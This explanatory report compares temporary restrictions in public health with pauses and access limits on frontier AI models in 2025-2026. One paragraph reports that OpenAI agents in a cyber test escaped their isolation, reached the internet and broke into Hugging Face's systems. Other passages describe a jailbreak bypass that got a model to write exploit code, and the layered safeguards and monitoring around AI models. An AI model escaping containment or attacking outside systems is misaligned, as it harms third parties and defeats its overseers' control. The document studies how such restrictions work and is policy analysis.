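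From then on, a lifetime exclusion added little to a one-year wait. If a man has not had sex with another man for a year, any infection he caught that way is far past the window period in which tests can miss it. The main remaining argument for a lifetime exclusion was that more infected donors would give blood banks more chances to release an infected unit by mistake, but computerised controls had made such mistakes rare.

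America's main blood-banking organisations asked in 2006 for the lifetime ban to be replaced with a one-year wait. In 2010 a federal advisory committee called the ban suboptimal but voted 9 to 6 to keep it, and recommended more research. By then, an Australian study had compared the five years before and after a change to a one-year wait and found no significant increase in HIV among donors. The FDA adopted a one-year wait in December 2015, about 13 years after the better tests and five years after the Australian study.

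In April 2020 the FDA cut the wait to three months. The pandemic had caused a severe shortage of blood, so turning donors away did more harm than before. The tests had not suddenly improved, but evidence that had existed for years was now enough to justify a shorter wait.

The FDA needed different evidence to replace the waiting period with questions about each donor's behaviour. American donation records could not show how often gay men in stable relationships had HIV, because those men were not allowed to donate. So the FDA paid for a separate study of about 1,600 gay and bisexual men and examined the experience of Britain and Canada, which had changed their rules in 2021 and 2022. In May 2023 it recommended asking all donors the same questions. Donors have to wait if, in the past three months, they have had anal sex with a new partner, or have had several partners and anal sex.

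A shortage of evidence explains only part of this delay. As with new drugs, the people harmed by over-caution were harder to see than anyone infected by a transfusion. The original policy also had no end date and didn't state what finding would end it, so nobody had to explain each year why it was still there. In the vaccine case, the agencies had to decide within days and in public.

#### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

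Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. Some scientists value it as a way to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic, while critics fear that an accident could start one. In 2014, after several safety lapses in American laboratories, none involving such experiments, the U.S. government stopped new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily.

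The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. Officials allowed six months for advice and three more for writing the policy, but the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) took 19 months to agree on its recommendations, and the government took almost 19 more to act on them. The White House published guidance in January 2017, and the health department's framework followed on 19 December 2017. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of such work, lifted the pause that day, according to its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

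NIH had hired the firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks, including the most important number, the absolute risk of an accident. The firm could estimate only relative risks, so it could show which experiments were more dangerous than others but not how dangerous any of them was. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), who worked there, explain why in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*. The United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents. The assessors found only one source of data on human error from biological laboratories, so they borrowed error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power.

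Counting accidents would not have been enough. By the rule of three, showing that a laboratory's risk of a serious release is below 1 in 10,000 a year would take 30,000 laboratory-years without one, such as 1,000 laboratories for 30 years. But a serious accident usually requires several smaller failures, which are much more common. If a release requires two independent failures, 300 trials of each without a failure can show that each has a risk below about 1 in 100, which suggests a joint risk below about 1 in 10,000. This calculation fails if one cause, such as an exhausted technician, can produce both failures.

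Ritterson and Casagrande wanted laboratories to report near misses as well as accidents, as American airlines have done since the 1970s. They thought spending $5 million a year on research and tracking would make a large difference. Human error mattered most in their assessment. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail.

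NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016) includes a recommendation that the government consider a system for collecting data on laboratory incidents. The White House guidance did not adopt it. The pause could end without the data because ending it depended on a policy rather than a measured level of risk. This kept the pause from lasting indefinitely, but it also left the basic question unanswered after three years. According to Ritterson and Casagrande, people were left arguing about what level of risk was acceptable because there were no absolute figures.

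The pause also stopped more than the government intended. A Gryphon analyst told the board that many researchers had halted work because they were unsure whether the pause covered it. He suggested giving them someone to ask.

The board had concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, and that most of that research could be funded after careful review. The 2017 framework followed that approach. Critics complained that it let almost everything through. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reports that the review panel examined only a handful of experiments and approved nearly all of them unchanged.

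On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause, to last "until a safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy" was in place, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). The order required the policy by 2 September 2025, a deadline the White House missed by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Britschgi there was no practical reason for the delay. He said the disputes were about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. If he is right, more data on accidents would not have settled the disputes.

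Few people were happy with the interim restriction, under which NIH suspended funding for 40 projects in July 2025. Critics of gain-of-function research objected that many of the projects involved bacteria and fungi that posed little danger to the public, and that hardly any involved viruses. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright accused NIH's virology staff of failing to report the riskiest projects. An interim restriction that relies on people to identify their own work can miss much of the dangerous research while stopping harmless projects.

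The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Work that might fall into that category needs a recommendation from an independent review body, which must be satisfied that the work falls outside it. The body should normally answer within 90 days. Research counts as potentially dangerous if experts would expect a harmful result with "non-trivial likelihood", which the policy does not define with a number.

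The suspension remains in place under the new policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that the government will lift it once agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review body. The body was due by 18 October 2026 and the guidance by 17 November, although another passage of the policy allows agencies until mid-January 2027. In early September 2026 the flagged projects were still on hold, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. Once the suspension ends, only projects that pass review can resume.

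Scientists disagree about whether the ban makes people safer. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban's broad categories would hinder the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead. Without an absolute estimate of the accident risk, neither side can show how many deaths the ban is likely to prevent or cause.

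Some of the missing data may now become available. In August 2026, nine years after Ritterson and Casagrande asked for a national reporting system, NIH published a draft biosafety policy with templates for reporting incidents. Officials must review the funding ban at least every four years, but the policy does not specify any finding that would end it.

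## Temporary restrictions on AI models in 2025 and 2026

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, also impose restrictions before anyone knows how dangerous a model is. In public health, a separate authority usually imposes restrictions on businesses, whereas AI developers have mostly written the conditions for their own restrictions and judged for themselves when they had met them. The US government intervened twice in the summer of 2026 but did not say publicly what would end either restriction.

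### The threshold for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which were stronger than those it had used for any earlier model. The company's safety policy requires ASL-3 when a model reaches a capability threshold, in this case a set level of ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The policy also requires ASL-3 when the company has not yet determined that a model is far enough below the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company had not determined this for Claude Opus 4 and applied the protections as a precaution.

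The rule resembles the strong form of the precautionary principle, because missing evidence counts against the model. But Anthropic still put the model on sale, with filters aimed at a narrow class of weapons questions, so the rule had little effect on most customers.

Anthropic could act quickly because it had started early. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model did not need the stronger safeguards, but the company began building them because it expected a later model might need them.

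The restriction has no end date, but Anthropic "may remove or adjust" the protections if it concludes that the model has not passed the threshold. That is hard to establish, because one successful test can show that a model helps a novice make a weapon, but a test that finds no such help may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. By June 2026 Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, and for its newest public model it extended the filters to most requests about biology and chemistry.

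A company that sets its own conditions can also change them. Obsolete's *Exclusive: Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that in 2023 Anthropic had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. The 2025 policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4, but not the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had originally promised. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It had published that change, but readers had to open a marked-up copy of the policy to find it.

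### Five layers and the failures they share

Anthropic describes its safeguards as "defense in depth", which is the idea behind the Swiss cheese model. Other developers use similar layers.

| Layer | Purpose | What Anthropic has made public |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | The model itself declines dangerous requests | Part of the baseline for all its models before May 2025 |
| Filters (classifiers) | Separate AI systems check requests and answers, and block dangerous ones | Triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions with Claude Fable 5, its public model of June 2026 |
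| Limits on access | Only approved organisations can use a version with fewer filters | A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers at first |
| Monitoring of use | Staff find misuse that got through, including attacks spread over many requests | 30 days' storage of all traffic on its most capable models |
| Security of the weights | Thieves cannot copy the model | More than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems |

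Filters restrict many harmless users to stop a few dangerous ones. Suppose people hold a million sessions a day, 100 of them harmful, and the filters trigger in 5%. Even if the filters catch all 100, only one in 500 flagged sessions is harmful. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its filters were stricter than ideal. To reduce the harm from false alarms, the company sent blocked requests to an older, less capable model instead of refusing them.

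Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets a user treat the model as if it had no safeguards, and found none. That is a good result, but it can't rule out much. By the rule of three, it suggests a rate below about one discovery per 330 hours, if every hour offers the same chance, so attackers who together spent 10,000 hours could still make up to 30. The UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find one, and relies on monitoring to detect it before many people use it.

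The five layers do not fail independently, because filters, access limits and monitoring all run on the developer's computers. A thief who copied the weights would escape all three, and only the model's own training would remain. This is why Anthropic strengthened its protection against theft at the same time as its filters. A developer that publishes open weights gives up the same three layers on purpose and cannot restore them.

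Approved access creates another shared weakness. If an attacker takes over a trusted organisation's account, the access limit has failed and the filters are already off, so only monitoring and the model's training remain. Staffing affects every layer, so a developer that launched with too few staff could weaken its filters, monitoring and security together, and tests of any one layer might not reveal the cause. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards by moving them from other teams.

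Most of these layers also assume that the danger comes from a user. In July 2026, during a test of cyber skills with reduced safeguards, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They reached the internet, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A filter on customers' requests could not have prevented this, because no customer was involved.

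### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview since April 2026 because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, about fifty organisations could use it to repair their own systems. Anthropic hoped to make models this capable available to everyone once it had built safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Wider release therefore depended on evidence that the new safeguards worked more than on a better estimate of the danger, much as a lockdown might be held until a vaccine is ready.

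On 9 June Anthropic judged that it had met the condition. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic released the same model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and on attempts to copy its abilities into other models. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity filters lifted. The filters were therefore the main barrier between the public and the model's more dangerous abilities.

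Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive under the export control rules to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

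The order therefore affected far more people than it named, much as the 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding stopped research it was not meant to cover. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide to the directive, called it an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need ways to identify their users. A developer that could identify its users might have kept the models available to Americans.

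#### The government's ground and Anthropic's objections

The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter, and it has not published the directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The source was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

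Anthropic complied but objected that the bypass was narrow and had led to no harm. It argued against recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one such bypass. No developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, it said, so applying the same standard to all models would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

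Anthropic's best argument was that withdrawing Fable 5 had taken little away from attackers. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three weaker models, two of them from other companies, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial interest in these results, but it named the models, and Amazon and the government reviewed the same evidence.

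On 12 June, however, the government could not yet know how much the bypass unlocked. If it had unlocked the abilities that Anthropic reserved for its partners, anyone in the world could have used them. Finding out took about two weeks, and unlike a cull of mink, the withdrawal was easy to undo. These reasons support a brief suspension of Fable 5, but they do not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the cybersecurity filters lifted and had nothing to gain from the bypass.

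#### The staged return

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The government issues its directive, and Anthropic withdraws both models from all users |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls on both models |
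| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The version with fewer safeguards came back first, because a known group of organisations used it. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating wider access for other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

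The company also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a technique on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low for added ability, since weaker models could do the same.

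Nobody outside the negotiations knows which of these changes satisfied the government. It may have lifted the controls because the new filter worked, because tests showed that the bypass exposed little, or because it had secured early access to later models. The next developer to receive such an order therefore cannot tell what it would have to show. American regulators published the number of cases and their advisers' vote within ten days of pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. The model was unavailable for nearly three weeks, and almost all the public evidence comes from its developer, which wanted the controls lifted.

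OpenAI delayed its next model, GPT-5.6, in the same month at the government's request. The government was concerned about cybersecurity, and OpenAI agreed under protest. It staggered the release in late June and made the model more widely available in July. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, notes that the delay was based on voluntary agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic had first signed with a government safety institute in August 2024. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but it had just seen the government remove a competitor's product in one evening, so the request probably carried more weight than the agreements did.

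### The company pauses of August to November

The June restrictions were meant to stop people from misusing a finished model. The break-in at Hugging Face made developers worry that their own models might escape or that thieves might break in, so from August onwards they also paused training and testing.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release while it strengthened and tested its defences. It also put its largest training run on hold. Other work stayed paused until OpenAI had moved it to upgraded environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about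 a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers.

OpenAI also adopted a rule for starting a pause. Its monitoring tools are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Up to an hour can therefore pass between detection and the pause, which is a long time for agents that act at a computer's speed.

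According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said at the time that its safeguards prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Three months later, Anthropic announced several restrictions of its own. The table sorts the main autumn measures by how they end.

| Measure | How it ends | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research | After 14 days | Fixed period |
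| Anthropic's hold on the general release of some new frontier models | When its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard | Condition |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model | In January at the earliest, and only if the company is satisfied with its progress on safety and security | Minimum period plus a condition |
| OpenAI's halt to the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September | When the company has balanced the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour | Condition, loosely stated |

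#### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human involvement. Anthropic can use the model for safety and security work as soon as it approves the model for internal use. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models.

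Anyone with access to the company's records can easily check the date, and nobody can prolong the wait by failing to finish a study. But research can go ahead on the fifteenth day even if the safety teams have found nothing conclusive. It is also not always clear which work has to wait. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety work or as an improvement in its abilities, and Anthropic decides which.

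#### The hold on general release

Anthropic has set no end date for its hold on general release. The company has said that its misuse filters must improve first, but it has not announced a numerical target, such as the share of harmful requests they must stop. It had kept Mythos-level abilities from the public on similar terms that spring, and ended that hold when it judged its new safeguards strong enough. A fixed date would be a poor substitute for this condition, because time alone does not improve a filter. A stated target would still let outsiders judge whether the company had met it.

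#### The pretraining delay

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

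The delay is mainly meant to allow time for better protection of the weights and better alignment, which means getting a model to act in line with human intentions. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, has set up highly restricted computing clusters, and is improving its training data. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, though this figure doesn't indicate how many remain.

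The January date is the earliest the restriction can end, whereas a sunset clause sets the latest. After that date, the restriction lasts until the company is satisfied with its progress. If the work goes slowly, the delay grows, as it should if the danger is real. But the company loses money every week it waits and alone decides when to stop, so it has an incentive to find the progress satisfactory.

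Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when training starts. It also notes that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing for a stock market listing. It concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the company very probably did postpone something. Outsiders cannot check whether the security work took six weeks, or whether it was good enough at the end.

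#### How much time six weeks buys

According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and, in his estimate, rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months. Those gaps show how far the delay could set Anthropic back against its competitors. The delay benefits everyone else by postponing dangerous capabilities, probably by much less than six weeks.

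The restriction covers one large training run at one company, while Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic had a one-in-four chance of being the first to reach a dangerous capability, and that its continuing research recovers three-quarters of the lost time. The six-week restriction would then postpone that capability by an average of 42 × ¼ × ¼ days, or about 2.6 days. If every leading developer had stopped for the same six weeks, the first factor of ¼ would be close to 1 and the postponement about four times as long. The benefit therefore depends on what competitors do and on how much progress requires large training runs.

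Counting the days also leaves out what the company does with them. If the new clusters prevent the theft of a dangerous model, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it postponed nothing. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the six weeks as time for staffing and technical changes, and the delay should be judged mainly by those changes.

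#### The halted rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. That is a much vaguer condition for resuming than the upgrades OpenAI was waiting for in some of its August pauses.

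### Who may order a halt, and when work may resume

Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and standards on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when operation may resume. The staged return of Fable 5 was a working example of a conditional restart, but the parties had to devise it in two weeks.

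American federal law had no procedure for the June case. An executive order signed ten days before the directive recognised the risks of frontier models but did not specify who could halt one, and it explicitly gave no authority to require approval of new models. The government therefore used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. This helps explain why the directive, which was about a faulty safeguard, was written in terms of nationality.

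State laws rely on disclosure. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules, with a 72-hour limit for reporting (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Neither law gives officials a general power to stop a model, but requiring a developer to follow its published framework can make the conditions it wrote for itself legally binding.

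A company can weaken that effect by promising less in the document that the law covers. The commentator Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and a separate main safety policy "for real". If the stricter conditions appear only in the voluntary policy, the company can change them without breaking the law.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or a similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can accept binding commitments from the developer instead. The Act sets no general test for allowing a withdrawn model back on the market.

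In China, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must register it and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues note that these rules mainly concern content and ordinary security, not catastrophe. Guidelines issued in 2025 divide the response to an AI emergency into four stages, ending with recovery. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets "red lines" that can trigger limits on developing or releasing a model.

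The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in the US Congress in July 2026. Perez argues that talk of a kill switch obscures harder questions, such as who may halt a system, on what evidence, and who is responsible if the stop fails or comes too late. Amodei wants regulators to be able to stop a model's training, internal use or release if they judge its risks unacceptable. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) combines speed limits on self-improvement with compulsory testing and with evaluators who work inside the companies. Zvi supports the general direction but doubts that tests and audits would have any force unless the law sets consequences for companies that do badly.

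A legal power to halt an AI system is useful only if someone can carry out the order. Perez examined 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, which two language models had sorted by a method fixed in advance, and found that in about 80% nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal authority for economic and informational harms, and mostly technical means for physical harms and for agents. Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain a working way to stop an agent at every site where someone could halt it, and emergency powers over the computing infrastructure it runs on.

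## How long a head start defenders need

A defender-first window gives selected defenders a new AI model before the public can use it. They can then find and repair software flaws before attackers have a model that finds the same flaws. A time limit works if the defenders can finish before it expires, because the public release then does much less harm.

Software security has long relied on time limits of this kind. By convention, whoever discovers a flaw tells the software's maintainers and waits 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The convention assumes that maintainers can fix flaws roughly as fast as others report them.

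### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders first access to Claude Mythos Preview. It opened on 7 April 2026 with about fifty partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June. Logan Graham, who leads the company's frontier red team, said the world had to prepare for abilities like the model's to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months", according to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*.

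Finding flaws proved to be the easy part. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. But Anthropic gave no total for the partners' fixes, so the best public record is for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The May figures for reports and patches are from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures are from the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

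| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Each week between the two dates, maintainers received about 149 reports and released about 23 patches. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. Every stage is limited by how fast people can work. Outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the possible flaws by November, and maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious one. Some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

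The number of fixes is in dispute. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 fixes in the public ledger where Anthropic tracks individual flaws, as Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The ledger is probably incomplete, since VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 published vulnerability records credited to Anthropic. Even the higher count of 629 fixes is only about 12% of the flaws reported.

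Some reports in the backlog need no patch. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. The model also tends to overrate severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The totals therefore overstate the danger, although maintainers still have to spend time checking false reports.

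A patch protects people only after they install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was, so defenders have not finished until users have updated their software. Anthropic tested this with 18 recent Firefox patches, and Mythos Preview built working attacks from eight of them. By October an openly available model could do similar work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

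Others also soon had access to a similar model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already on general release in May and came close to Mythos Preview on most tests of writing attacks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. OpenAI could still monitor its users and block some of them, so GPT-5.5 was less useful to attackers than an unmonitored model would have been. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, limiting early access to the partners kept little of that ability from attackers, though Mythos may still have been better at exploiting the flaws it found.

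### The chance that defenders finish first

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the head start as a race. Selected defenders receive the model at the start and deploy their protection at a rate μ. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or a large criminal group, find a substitute at a rate λ, perhaps by stealing the model, training their own or using a rival's. The developer releases the model to everyone at time τ. The defenders win only if they finish before the adversaries find a substitute and before the release.

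Both times are random, and each rate stays constant. The probability density for the defenders finishing at time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that the adversaries are still searching at that moment is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over the length of the window gives

Chance that defenders are first = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defenders finish first. The second is the chance that at least one side would have finished by time τ if both kept going.

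Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95 a year, so adversaries need about 12.6 months on average. If μ is 2 a year, defenders need six months on average. That rate is slightly slower than Commey's baseline of 2.5 but within the range the paper tests. The table compares this case with one in which defenders work twice as fast.

| Public release | Defenders need six months on average (μ = 2) | Defenders need three months on average (μ = 4) |
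|---|---|---|
| After three months | 35% | 57% |
| After six months | 52% | 74% |
| After a year | 64% | 80% |
| Never | 68% | 81% |

Extending the window from six months to a year adds 12 percentage points to the slower defenders' chance of success. Extending it from a year to forever adds less than four, because there is only a 5% chance that neither side has finished after a year. With a six-month window, doubling the defenders' speed raises their chance from 52% to 74%, which is higher than the slower defenders' chance would be even if the developer never released the model.

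The window is nearly useless when defenders are slow and adversaries are fast. With μ at 0.5 and λ at 4, Commey finds that a one-year window gives defenders an 11% chance, and extending it indefinitely would add less than one percentage point.

Glasswing had run for nine weeks when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. With μ at 2, a nine-week head start gives defenders only a 27% chance. But Fable 5's cybersecurity filters preserved part of the head start after the release.

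The open-source results also suggest that a rate of 2 a year is far too high for volunteers. At that rate, defenders would have had a 68% chance of finishing by 2 November. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, which fits a rate of about 0.23 a year. At 0.23, even permanent restriction would give them only a one-in-five chance of finishing first. This estimate is rough because Anthropic sent many reports late in the period and some needed no patch. Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Customers of a separate Anthropic tool, which used a less capable model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Money for checking reports and writing patches may therefore protect open-source software better than a few more months of secrecy.

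#### What the formula leaves out

Commey assumed the rates for illustration rather than estimating them from data. The model also treats the two sides' times as independent, so it leaves out events that affect both, such as a rival release that gives them the same tool on the same day. Constant rates also mean that an adversary who has searched for a year is no closer to success than one who began this morning, which is unrealistic if the adversary is a company training its own model.

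The formula also assumes that no selected defender leaks access. If each organisation has a 1% chance a year of leaking access to an attacker, λ rises from 0.95 to about 1.45 with 50 partners and about 2.95 with 200. The slower defenders' chance of being first in a one-year window then falls from 64% to 56% with 50 partners, or 40% with 200. Expanding Glasswing fourfold allowed more organisations to protect themselves, but it also gave attackers more accounts to target.

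When Commey includes costs and benefits beyond defenders' head start, the best window at the baseline is 1.72 years. That is much longer than the head start alone would justify, because the delay also postpones misuse by less skilled attackers. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, since it is close to the two-year maximum the model allows.

### The defenders who are shut out

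Restricting access also delays every defender outside the selected group. A hospital or a volunteer maintainer cannot steal a model or train one, and may be slower to find a substitute than a foreign intelligence service. Commey proves that whenever sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster than excluded defenders do, restriction gives the adversaries more time with the capability, on average, than those defenders get.

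At the baseline rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for excluded defenders, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute for the model after a year. Releasing the model then would help the remaining 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders, which is more defenders than adversaries if the two groups are equally large.

This does not show that release is better. Opportunistic attackers, who have little skill or money, would rarely find a substitute for the model on their own, so nearly all of them would gain from a release. An adversary may also do more damage with a model than a defender can prevent. If the rates are reversed, with adversaries at 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders.

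Commey tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards was the best policy in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges chosen and are not probabilities. For example, permanent control was best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones.

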